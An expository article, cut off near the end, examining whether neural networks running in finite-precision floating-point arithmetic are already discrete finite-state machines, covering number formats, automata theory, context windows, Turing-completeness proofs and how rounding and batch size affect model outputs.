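# Does finite-precision arithmetic make neural networks already discrete?

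## Number formats, states and symbolic descriptions

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them, with no record of what they mean. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it, therefore look for a shorter description that a person could read and check, made up of a modest number of internal conditions and the rules connecting them.

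Mathematicians usually treat a network's numbers as real numbers, which vary continuously, but computers store each one in a fixed number of bits, often 16 and sometimes only 4. Every number in the network is therefore one of finitely many bit patterns. Whether this already makes the network the discrete object that a symbolic account would describe depends on what "discrete" means. The idea has some appeal because a digital computer is the standard example of a machine that works on symbols.

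### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies them by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer computes are called its activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the input. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) define a network this way in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, except that every number belongs to a finite set and every operation rounds its result.

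Most language models are transformers, or hybrids that contain transformer layers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. In the equations of *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026), each layer adds two updates to that vector: one from attention, which gathers information from earlier positions, and one from a function that works on each position separately. This vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has a model dimension of 8,192, which means 8,192 numbers per position. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) have a wider stream, with several vectors at each position.

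### Floating-point formats and rounding

A floating-point format is a finite set of numbers with a rule for rounding results back into the set. Each number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set a power of two, and significand (or "mantissa") bits that set the digits multiplied by that power. Engineers write ExMy for a format with x exponent bits and y significand bits.

The smallest format in common use is E2M1, with four bits in all. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, set out the standard for it. Write S, E and M for the numbers in the sign, exponent and significand fields. The value is then

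(−1)^S × 2^(E−1) × (1 + M/2) when E is 1, 2 or 3,

(−1)^S × M/2 when E is 0.

The non-negative values are 0 and 0.5 for E = 0, 1 and 1.5 for E = 1, 2 and 3 for E = 2, and 4 and 6 for E = 3. The sign bit adds their negatives. This makes 16 bit patterns but only 15 different numbers, because +0 and −0 are equal. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows from 0.5 near zero to 2 between 4 and 6.

Exact results often fall into those gaps and must be rounded. The usual rule picks the nearest number in the set and breaks ties in favour of the one whose last significand bit is 0. Thus 2.4 becomes 2 and 2.6 becomes 3, while in the tied cases 2.5 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4. The standard also requires chips to support clamping, which turns anything too large into 6.

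A single neuron illustrates the rule. Suppose its inputs are 1.5 and 2, its weights are 2 and −0.5, and its constant is 0.5. The products, 3 and −1, and their sum, 2, are all in the set. Adding the constant gives 2.5, which is not in the set, so the neuron outputs 2. Real chips lose less precision than this. NVIDIA's hardware multiplies 4-bit inputs but accumulates the products in higher precision, according to the company's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

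A 4-bit number in these formats can take only fifteen values, all between −6 and 6. Few networks could use those values unscaled, so the formats add a shared scale. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers has one 8-bit scale, always a power of two, which multiplies every number in the block. If the largest number in a block is 0.7, the standard's procedure gives the block a scale of 1/8. The hardware divides 0.7 by 1/8 to get 5.6 and rounds that to 6, which represents 0.75 once multiplied by the scale. In the same block, 0.2 becomes 0.1875 and 0.02 becomes 0. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16, with a finer 8-bit scale for each block and a further 32-bit scale for the whole array. The scales greatly extend the range, but each block still has a fixed number of bits, which is 136 in MXFP4.

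Adding one bit to a format doubles the number of patterns:

| Bits per number | Common formats | Bit patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | E2M1 (in MXFP4 and NVFP4) | 16 |
| 8 | E4M3, E5M2 | 256 |
| 16 | FP16, BF16 | 65,536 |
| 32 | FP32 | 4,294,967,296 |

In the 8-, 16- and 32-bit formats a few of these patterns stand for "not a number" or, in most cases, infinity.

### What current models use

No single row of that table describes a current model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to NVIDIA's training software, still treats BF16 (eight exponent bits and seven significand bits) as standard practice for training, and 8 or 4 bits as more aggressive choices. But NVIDIA's researchers had already described 8-bit training as widely adopted in 2025, and by 2026 the company had trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens largely in NVFP4. The engineers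 kept the final 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embedding layers and several other parts. To measure the effect of the 4-bit arithmetic, they switched copies of the run to BF16 at three points. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.4% on average.

DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model, mixes formats differently. It sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In the later stages of training, the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the experts' weights, rounds it to 4-bit MXFP4, and converts the result to 8 bits for the computation. When the model serves users, it uses the 4-bit expert weights directly.

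Serving in 4 bits lowers a model's accuracy only slightly. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared the BF16 version of its Super model with the released NVFP4 version. Both solved 52.2% of the software-repair problems in SWE-Bench Verified. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the 4-bit version scored 75.4% and the BF16 version 76.5%. The largest drop in the comparison was 2.4 points, on Terminal-Bench. Companies with closed models publish less about their formats, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that its Claude models computed next-token probabilities in BF16, while the compiler for one type of chip could convert some of the operations to 32 bits.

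This mixture of formats will probably last for some time. In past cycles, new training formats took three to four years to spread widely, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). The mixture also makes the phrase "4-bit model" misleading, because usually only the weights and the inputs to certain multiplications have four bits. In NVIDIA's recipe, those multiplications output BF16 or FP32 numbers, so each resulting activation has at least 65,536 possible bit patterns, not 16.

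### States, groups and labels

A finite-state machine is a device with finitely many states whose next state depends only on its present state and the next input. Suppose, for example, that a thermostat's sensor reports the temperature in 8 bits, giving 256 possible readings from 0.0 to 25.5 °C in steps of 0.1 °C. The thermostat groups readings below 19 °C as "cold" and the rest as "warm". It turns the heating on only after two cold readings in a row, to avoid reacting every time somebody opens a door.

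This thermostat needs three states: off, waiting and on. A cold reading moves it from off to waiting or from waiting to on, and leaves it on if it is already on. A warm reading moves it to off from any state.

The grouping into "cold" and "warm" is a partition, a division of the possible states into non-overlapping groups with one label each. Here the states are the sensor's 256 readings. A symbolic description describes a system using such labelled groups and rules relating the labels. The rules in the last paragraph form one. They leave out nearly everything about the reading, including exact values such as 17.3 °C, but are enough to predict exactly when the heating will run.

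Not every partition does this. Sorting the readings by whether their last digit is even or odd also unambiguously gives each reading one of two labels, with 128 readings per label. But nobody could predict the heating from these labels without going back to the temperature itself.

Useless groupings of states vastly outnumber useful ones. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a "property" as any set of internal states, so a system with N possible states has 2^N properties. A single E2M1 number, with its 16 patterns, has 65,536 properties, and the 256 readings have about 10^77. The paper treats most of these sets as arbitrary divisions that may not correspond to anything the network reliably uses.

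### Three meanings of "discrete"

In the most literal sense, "discrete" means having finitely many values. The sensor is discrete in this sense, and so is every floating-point format. A finite set of values can in principle be listed in full, but the list can be very long. A residual stream of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has 131,072 bits at a single token position, and the number of possible bit patterns has more than 39,000 digits.

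People also call a system discrete when its states survive small disturbances. A light switch is discrete in this sense because a slight nudge leaves it where it was. The thermostat's readings are not, because a faint draught changes 21.3 to 21.2. The label "warm" survives that draught, but only because 21.3 is well above the threshold. At 19.0, the same draught would change the label too.

Rounding creates thresholds of this sort. In E2M1, when a number moves from 2.49 to 2.51, its rounded value jumps from 2 to 3. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* that this happens constantly in 4-bit training. The optimiser makes tiny changes to a high-precision master weight, and when that weight is near a rounding boundary, its 4-bit version flips back and forth between neighbouring values. A large number elsewhere in the block can cause the same flipping by changing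 the block's shared scale.

Wang and colleagues at the chip maker AMD measured the effect on a 20-billion-parameter model in simulated 4-bit arithmetic. Over each window of 200 training steps, they added up how far each weight's unrounded and rounded values had moved. Where the rounded value had moved more than four times as far, they reset the unrounded master weight to its current rounded value, in the middle of the rounding interval. This lowered the validation loss of 4-bit training from 3.3418 to 3.3350, closing about half of the remaining gap to BF16 training, which reached 3.3283. The extra steps that 4-bit training needed to reach a target loss fell from 20% to 5%. The experiment tracked weights during training, not activations in a finished model, so it does not measure how often flips matter once a model is in use. It does show that having only 16 patterns does not protect against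 small disturbances, because rounding makes them larger near a boundary.

Some of the confusion may come from the hardware. Engineers build memory cells so that a voltage slightly below its proper level still counts as a 1, which lets stored bits survive electrical noise. This protects a bit pattern once it is in memory, but it doesn't make the network behave similarly when a slightly different input produces a neighbouring pattern. Stability also doesn't require a finite set of values. A ball in a tray with two hollows can be anywhere along a continuous line, yet it settles in one of the hollows and stays there through a gentle shake. Finding out whether trained networks have anything like these hollows requires experiments.

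The sense of "discrete" closest to what interpretability researchers want is having separate parts that stand for things, as the words of a sentence do. Pierucci and colleagues give a usable test for whether something inside a network represents a distinction. It must vary systematically with some regularity across a defined class of contexts, and it must take part reproducibly in the network's computation or output. The thermostat's "cold" state passes this test. The last bit of an E2M1 number distinguishes 2 from 3, and 4 from 6, but nothing in the format connects that bit to any feature of the text a model processes. The bit might matter in a particular network, but showing that would require studying the network.

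Even passing the test would not guarantee a description that people can understand. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a language model may use stable distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, though they present this as a possibility to investigate rather than a finding. If they are right, a researcher could locate such a distinction, measure it and change it without being able to say what it means.

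Finite precision limits each number in any network that a computer can run to finitely many values, but it doesn't ensure that the network's states survive disturbances or that its parts stand for things. A network with random weights has the same number formats and exactly as many possible bit patterns as a trained network of the same design, but it has learned nothing for labels to describe. Even to be a finite-state machine, the whole network needs a limit on memory as well as finite precision, because a standard transformer stores more activations as its text grows longer.

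## The argument that a floating-point network is a finite-state machine

The argument that a network on a real computer is a finite-state machine has three premises:

1. Each stored value has finitely many bit patterns.
2. The number of stored values has a fixed upper limit.
3. The present state and the next input together determine the next state.

If all of these are true, the network has a finite number of possible states, found by multiplying together the number of bit patterns each stored value can take. The network's computation determines which state comes next.

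This reasoning is older than floating-point networks. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), Kleene studied nets of idealised neurons that either fire or stay quiet, and then any device with finitely many parts that each have finitely many conditions. He counted the states by the same multiplication. Kleene also proved that these devices can detect exactly the "regular" patterns, which are those built up from short patterns using alternatives, sequence and repetition. For example, they can detect "an odd number of 1s" but not "some a's followed by equally many b's". Conversely, Marvin Minsky's 1967 theorem states that for every finite-state machine, some neural net behaves identically. According to *Minsky's neural automata* (2002), a short summary of the proof, the net has one unit for each combination of a machine state and an input symbol, plus one for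 each output symbol.

### Which premises are safe

The number formats in current models all have fixed widths, so each value has finitely many possible bit patterns. Mixing formats doesn't change this, because the widths still add up to a finite number of bits.

The present state and input determine the next state only if "state" means the bit-level state, meaning all stored bits that can affect later behaviour. The weights stay the same while a model is in use, so they belong to the rule for computing the next state, not to the state itself. That rule must also specify the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because rounding can make the sum depend on it.

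The number of stored values is where network designs differ most.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network computes an output from one fixed-size input and keeps no information between inputs. As a finite-state machine, it has a single state, and a table with one row per possible input describes it completely. For example, the table for a neuron with two E2M1 inputs has 16 × 16 = 256 rows. The table for a network that classifies 28 × 28 greyscale images with 8 bits per pixel has about 10^1,888 rows.

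The table is finite, but its entries are almost unrestricted, and a network can match even a table filled in at random. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weights and operations are all floating-point. To represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs, such networks need a first layer that can give different outputs for different inputs. The paper proves that this is also sufficient, under mild conditions on the fixed function that each neuron applies. With tanh, the result covers all finite inputs. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it covers inputs smaller than an eighth of the format's largest number.

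### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a list of D numbers, called the hidden state, after each symbol. If each number has k bits, the list has kD bits and therefore 2^(kD) possible patterns. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) state in Proposition 1 of *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a finite-state machine with 2^(kD) states can represent the network. For 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, that is 2^65,536 states, a number with 19,729 digits.

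In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) show how to build the automaton with a procedure that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The automaton has one state for each bit pattern of the hidden state. For every state and input symbol, running the network's update once gives a new bit pattern, and the automaton moves to the state for that pattern. Its accepting states are those from which the network would output "accept".

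Korsky and Berwick also prove the converse, by a construction much like Minsky's. For the thermostat with the states off, waiting and on, which receives readings of "cold" and "warm", the network has six hidden units, one for each pair of a reading and a state. At any moment one unit is 1 and the others are 0. If the cold/waiting unit is 1 and another cold reading arrives, the reading adds 1 to all three "cold" units. The active unit adds 1 to cold/on and warm/off, which represent the machine's two possible moves from waiting. Only cold/on receives 2. The network then subtracts 1 from each total and replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves cold/on at 1 and the rest at 0.

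At 16 bits per number, these six units have 2^96 possible patterns, or about 8 × 10^28. If the network starts with warm/off active, only three of those patterns ever occur. 2^(kD) counts every pattern the memory could hold, so it is an upper limit, and the smallest automaton with the same behaviour may have far fewer states.

A network with 2^(kD) patterns also cannot imitate every machine with that many states. With 4,096 units and two input symbols, Korsky and Berwick's construction covers machines of up to 2,048 states. In *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, Svete and Cotterell (2023) proved a limit on how few units any such construction can use. To represent an arbitrary deterministic finite-state language model, a recurrent network needs a number of units at least proportional to the number of states times the number of symbols.

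Some recurrent designs cannot simulate even very small finite-state machines. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) examines newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet on parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Counting the 1s takes more and more bits as the input grows, but a two-state machine can solve the task by switching state at every 1. A network with one stored number h would do the same by replacing h with 1 − h at every 1 and leaving it unchanged at every 0.

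That update multiplies h by −1, but the standard versions of these designs allowed only multipliers from 0 to 1 (or, for matrices, eigenvalues in that range). With such multipliers, a long run of 1s makes the stored value either grow steadily or approach a limit, until finite precision can no longer distinguish one step from the next. Grazzi and colleagues proved that these networks cannot solve parity for inputs of every length. Such a network could therefore have an enormous number of bit patterns and still be unable to act as a two-state machine. Allowing negative multipliers removed this limitation.

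In a fixed number format, every counter eventually stops. An FP32 counter that adds 1 at each step gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the next number in the format is 16,777,218 and the tie-breaking rule rounds 16,777,217 back down. A well-known paper, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018), appears to contradict the finite-state conclusion. It argues that an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, can count without limit at "finite precision". The LSTM could then recognise any number of a's followed by equally many b's, which no finite-state machine can do. The conflict comes from the term "finite precision". *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) classes this model as one of logarithmic precision, in which the number of bits may grow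 slowly with the length of the input.

In practice, Weiss and colleagues' trained networks failed long before that. They trained an LSTM with 10 units on strings of up to 100 a's and 100 b's. It generalised well up to 256 of each, then began to reject correct strings and accept those with one b too many. The network had learned to count slightly inaccurately, for instance adding 0.99 for an a and subtracting 0.98 for a b, and these small errors accumulated. Its mistakes had little to do with its finite number of bit patterns.

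### Transformers and the context window

A transformer's memory grows with the length of its text, so the finite-state machine argument applies directly only if that length is limited. In deployed models, the limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, worked out the states for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K. They take the state to be the text in the window, since the text determines everything the model computes from it. The number of non-empty texts that fit is

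T + T^2 + … + T^K.

Each new token lengthens the text until the window is full. After that, adding a token at the end means deleting the oldest one. The paper's smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From the state 011, the model can move only to 110 or 111.

Some software instead keeps vectors that it computed while a deleted token was still in the window. The state then includes these vectors as well as the visible text, but the vectors still have a fixed maximum number of bits.

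At the scale of real models, with a vocabulary of 2^17 (131,072) tokens and a window of one million tokens, the number of states has about 5.1 million digits. Most of these states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible texts as roughly T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next at a typical point. Even if b were only 10, the count would have about a million digits. Zekri and colleagues compare the table of transitions for GPT-3 (2020), which has about 10^9,632 non-zero entries, with the model's training data, which had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Almost all the entries therefore come from generalisation, and the table does not explain how the model generalises.

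Finite precision forces a simplification, by making many different texts share the same internal pattern, but only for long texts. A single residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and so 2^65,536 possible patterns. With a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens, there are 2^(17n) texts of exactly n tokens. For n = 3,855, that is 2^65,535, and including all shorter texts adds less than a thousandth of one percent. The vector therefore has almost twice as many patterns as there are texts of up to 3,855 tokens, or a little under 3,000 English words. At 3,856 tokens, the texts outnumber the patterns, so some must share one. Excluding the BF16 patterns for infinity and "not a number" lowers the limit only from 3,855 to 3,853 tokens.

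A trained model may well produce the same vector for many texts, and it may ignore most of the differences between the others. But up to that length, the number format alone doesn't require it to treat any two texts alike, and a transformer has one or more such vectors at every token position.

The argument requires a fixed amount of memory, so it doesn't apply if the window can grow. Other proofs still show that fixed-precision transformers recognise only regular languages in a single pass, even over inputs of unlimited length. With a growing window, a transformer can go beyond regular languages if it can write intermediate steps and read them back. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that if the window grows with the input length n as some function s(n), at least as large as n, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with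 memory proportional to s(n). A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The number of bits in each of the transformer's values stays constant, so the extra memory comes entirely from the window.

*Position* (2026) objects that results of this kind describe a family of systems, one for each input length, whereas a deployed model has a single window of fixed size. This seems right for the model as it runs, and the memory premise holds. The software around the model then determines what happens to text that no longer fits in the window.

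### Random sampling

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. The same text can therefore lead to different continuations, which seems to violate the premise that the present state and input determine the next state.

The randomness affects only which token the software picks, and the next state follows from that choice. The result is a probabilistic finite-state automaton, a finite-state machine with a probability on each transition between states. Svete and Cotterell proved that simple recurrent language models are equivalent to a subclass of these automata, which Nowak and colleagues call deterministic because the current state and the chosen token always lead to a single next state. A constant-precision recurrent model that may also write hidden reasoning steps still has a finite set of states, but Nowak and colleagues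 found that it can match every probabilistic finite-state automaton, since several hidden sequences can then lead to the same visible text.

Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which computes each number from its own stored bits. Including those bits in the state makes the whole system deterministic.

Zekri and colleagues treated the model as a finite chain of random steps and proved that, if it keeps generating, the frequencies of its states approach one fixed distribution, whatever the prompt was. In their 14-state example, this took about 300 steps at the usual sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are. It took 30 steps at twice the usual temperature, and a million steps were not enough at a fifth of the usual temperature.

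For a large model, the bound on the speed of convergence is too weak to be useful. It depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. The probabilities of reaching the T^K possible full windows sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/T^K. At a realistic window size, the bound does not fall by half until the model has generated more tokens than there are possible full windows. Actual convergence may be much faster, but counting the states cannot show that it is.

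### Tools and external memory

Models often run code, search the web and save files, and a file can hold information after it has left the context window. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the premise that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, then adds a memory that the model can read and write. The experiment used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with a dictionary of named text strings as the memory. Fixed prompts described the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. For each prompt, the model's output specified a symbol to store, a direction to move and the next prompt to fetch, and simple text-matching code carried out these instructions. Given an unlimited dictionary, the system could perform any computation.

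The model in this experiment is still a finite-state machine, and the unlimited memory is in the dictionary. If "the system" includes the dictionary, it is finite-state only if the dictionary has a maximum size. With a one-terabyte drive in place of the dictionary, the combined system has another 8 × 10^12 bits of state but is still finite. If someone can always add another drive, a Turing machine is the more natural description.

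*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a language model with a bounded window can be universal without a separate memory. The window moves along a string of any length, and each new output is added to the end of the string. The model reads that output again when the window reaches it, so the string works as a queue. With a single system prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine of this kind. In ordinary generation, by contrast, text that leaves the window is lost unless the software saves it.

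A network with built-in memory can still be a finite-state machine. A neural Turing machine, for example, reads and writes an array, but *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes that at finite precision the machine is no more powerful than a finite automaton, because the array does not grow with the input. More generally, *Neural Computers* (2026) states that a network with fixed weights can be universal only if it has infinitely many possible memory states.

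### Turing-completeness with unlimited precision

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proves the best-known theorem on the other side, that recurrent networks of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, a property called Turing-completeness. It also proves that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. These networks have no external memory and store a fixed number of values, so the theorem seems at first to contradict the 2^(kD) bound.

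Their construction keeps the memory in the digits of the stored numbers. Two stacks, lists that allow adding and removing only at the top, can do the work of a Turing machine's tape. The network represents each stack as a fraction q between 0 and 1, with an empty stack as 0. Its operations are

add a 0: q becomes q/4 + 1/4,

add a 1: q becomes q/4 + 3/4,

remove the top symbol s: q becomes 4q − 2s − 1.

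Adding 1, then 0, then 1 to an empty stack gives 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. In binary, these are 0.11, 0.0111 and 0.110111. Each 1 is stored as the binary digits 11 and each 0 as 01, with the newest symbol first. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2 and replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Here 4 × 0.859375 − 2 is 1.4375, which becomes 1, the symbol added last. Removing that symbol restores the previous value, 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375.

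A stack of a thousand symbols thus needs a number with two thousand binary digits. Weiss and colleagues calculate that a 32-bit number can hold roughly 15 symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag's values are fractions of unlimited length, which violates the premise that each value has finitely many patterns. They point out that if each unit could output only 0 or 1, the network could simulate only finite automata. The later proof for transformers in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) also allows arbitrary precision inside the network.

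The theorem and the 2^(kD) bound are therefore compatible, because they concern different machines. Only the fixed-precision machine can run on a chip, but a list of its states isn't necessarily the best description of it. A laptop with fixed memory is a finite-state machine by the same argument, yet programmers explain its software in terms of variables and procedures, not bit patterns. They can do so because people wrote the software using those variables and procedures. Nobody wrote a trained network that way, and we can't tell by counting its states whether it has anything comparable.

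## How rounding affects what a network computes

A network counts as a single finite-state machine only if the order of addition is fixed, and a file of trained weights does not specify that order. The order depends on the chip and the software, and on a busy server it can change from one minute to the next.

### The order of addition

With real numbers, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition lacks this property, called associativity, because the computer rounds intermediate results. In the 4-bit format E2M1, where 4 and 6 are neighbours, adding 4, 1 and 1 can give two answers:

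(4 + 1) + 1 = 4, because 4 + 1 = 5 rounds to 4 both times,

4 + (1 + 1) = 6, because 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6 need no rounding.

Wider formats push the discrepancy into later digits but don't remove it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers that sum to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives). Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of zero. A large model adds thousands of products to compute a single activation, so how it groups them can easily affect the last few bits.

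### Batch size and temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. With hosted models, it often doesn't. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation, that a GPU's cores work in parallel and the chip adds their results in whatever order they finish, because a language model typically generates text without any operation that works this way. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

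The post instead attributes the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which changes with demand. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum into pieces, give them to different cores and combine the partial totals. This turns ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + b) + (c + d), which can round differently. The result of a request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

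To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, even the fastest version of the new software was slower than the default, taking 42 seconds instead of 26.

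The same weights thus define different bit-level machines on different setups. Someone who wants a single machine can specify the chip, the software and the batch size, or treat the whole server as the machine, with every user's request as part of its input. Both options are legitimate, but each describes only one installation. Interpretability researchers want to explain what the weights have learned, and the weights are the same in every installation. Bit-level differences may matter little for that purpose, as the two birthplaces show, since Queens is part of New York City.

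Rounding differences can disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on text it generated, and the program that generates the text often rounds differently from the one that computes the updates. In a Thinking Machines experiment on maths problems, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected. It did not collapse when they corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree bit for bit.

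### How rounding errors grow and shrink

A rounding error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which may enlarge or shrink it. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, give a bound for a single step. Let ε be the format's largest relative rounding error, which is 2^−11 for FP16 and 2^−24 for FP32. Suppose the step computes a function f that never enlarges a difference between two inputs by more than a factor L. Ignoring much smaller terms, the error in the result is then at most

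L × ε × |x| + ε × |f(x)|,

where |x| is the length of the input vector. The first term comes from rounding the input and the second from rounding the result. Changing from FP16 to FP32 makes ε 8,192 times smaller but leaves L as it was. Wong and colleagues therefore distinguish rounding error from the network's own sensitivity, which extra precision cannot cure. In their example, moving one input of a small network from 0 to δ changes the output to −2 tanh(4δ). For small δ that is about eight times the change in the input, whatever the format.

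Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured what happens in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted a prompt's input vectors slightly in a chosen direction and compared the model's final vector before and after. The outcome depended mainly on the size of the shift:

- In the stable regime, the shift is so small that rounding erases it, and the output stays identical to the last bit.
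- In the chaotic regime, a somewhat larger shift survives the first rounding and later layers can amplify it. The output jumps by an amount that has little to do with the direction of the shift.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough to outweigh the rounding, and the output changes most in response to the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

The same pattern appeared in BF16, FP32 and FP64, at different shift sizes. In FP32, the largest shift that left Llama's output unchanged averaged about 9 × 10^−11 over 4,096 directions. This limit varied little across directions, although in exact arithmetic the model would multiply a shift by 615 in the most sensitive direction and shrink it almost to zero in the least sensitive. The edges of these plateaus therefore seem to depend on how values happen to round, not on what the network has learned to respond to.

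The jumps between plateaus were also small. The largest overall movement of the output vector was 0.015 for Llama on questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, and below 0.0004 in the other three combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the change in output divided by the change in input had a median of 0 and a mean of 8.84 million. The mean is high because the input steps were tiny.

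Movements this small matter when two next tokens are almost equally probable. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tested a fine grid of inputs within 10^−8 of it along each axis. The more probable token differed between about 16% of neighbouring grid points, which split the grid into roughly 800 separate regions. These regions are noise rather than categories. When the researchers averaged 100 runs with small random disturbances, the erratic behaviour largely disappeared. The measured sensitivity was then about 600, close to its theoretical value of 615, compared with more than 900 in a single run.

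### Feedback loops

In ordinary generation, the software feeds only the chosen token back to the model. This discards many small differences in the model's next-token probabilities. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied loops that keep them. After a fixed prompt, the model receives an average of the vectors for all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by its own next-token probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities, which are used to calculate the average that replaces the previous one. Depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added to the residual stream, a loop either settled into repeating text, such as "is it is it", or wandered chaotically.

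Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice each in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 64-bit arithmetic and changing only how the software grouped the loops into batches. The two runs moved more than 1% apart in 190 of the chaotic loops, but stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps in 182 of the repeating loops. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic loops and only 7 of the repeating ones. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed, every pair of runs matched bit for bit.

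In a chaotic loop, a small difference grows on average by a factor of e^λ per step. In one of Jones's scans, the median λ among chaotic loops was 0.30. At that rate, a rounding difference of one part in 10^16 reaches 1% after ln(10^14)/0.30 ≈ 107 steps.

Repeating loops instead shrink small differences, and for some of them Jones proved that nearby states converge on the repeating cycle even in exact arithmetic. Coarser rounding made the loops less reproducible. In BF16, the two runs diverged within one or two steps in almost every case, including the repeating loops.

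Jones also tested ordinary generation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At temperature zero, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. For three reasoning models, which write out long working and pick their tokens at random, it altered between 10.2% and 21.5% of answers. All 132 of these changes occurred where a model had reached its token limit in at least one of the two runs. No answer changed in the 477 cases where the model finished within the limit both times. When one model was rerun with a higher limit, 17.2% of its answers still changed, so it is unclear how often answers change when a model has enough room to finish.

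### A network that computes by rounding

Rounding can also make a network more powerful. Without the fixed function that each neuron applies to its sum, a network of many layers is in theory no more powerful than a single layer, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying by their product. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that rounding on a real computer lets these "linear" networks compute things a single linear layer can't.

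The effect occurs very close to zero. The smallest ordinary FP32 number is 2^−126, or about 10^−38, and OpenAI's software replaced smaller results with 0 in most operations. If a layer's exact output is 0.6 × 2^−126, the software stores 0. Doubling the input of a linear function should double its output, but here the output rises from 0 to 1.2 × 2^−126, so the neuron in effect has a threshold.

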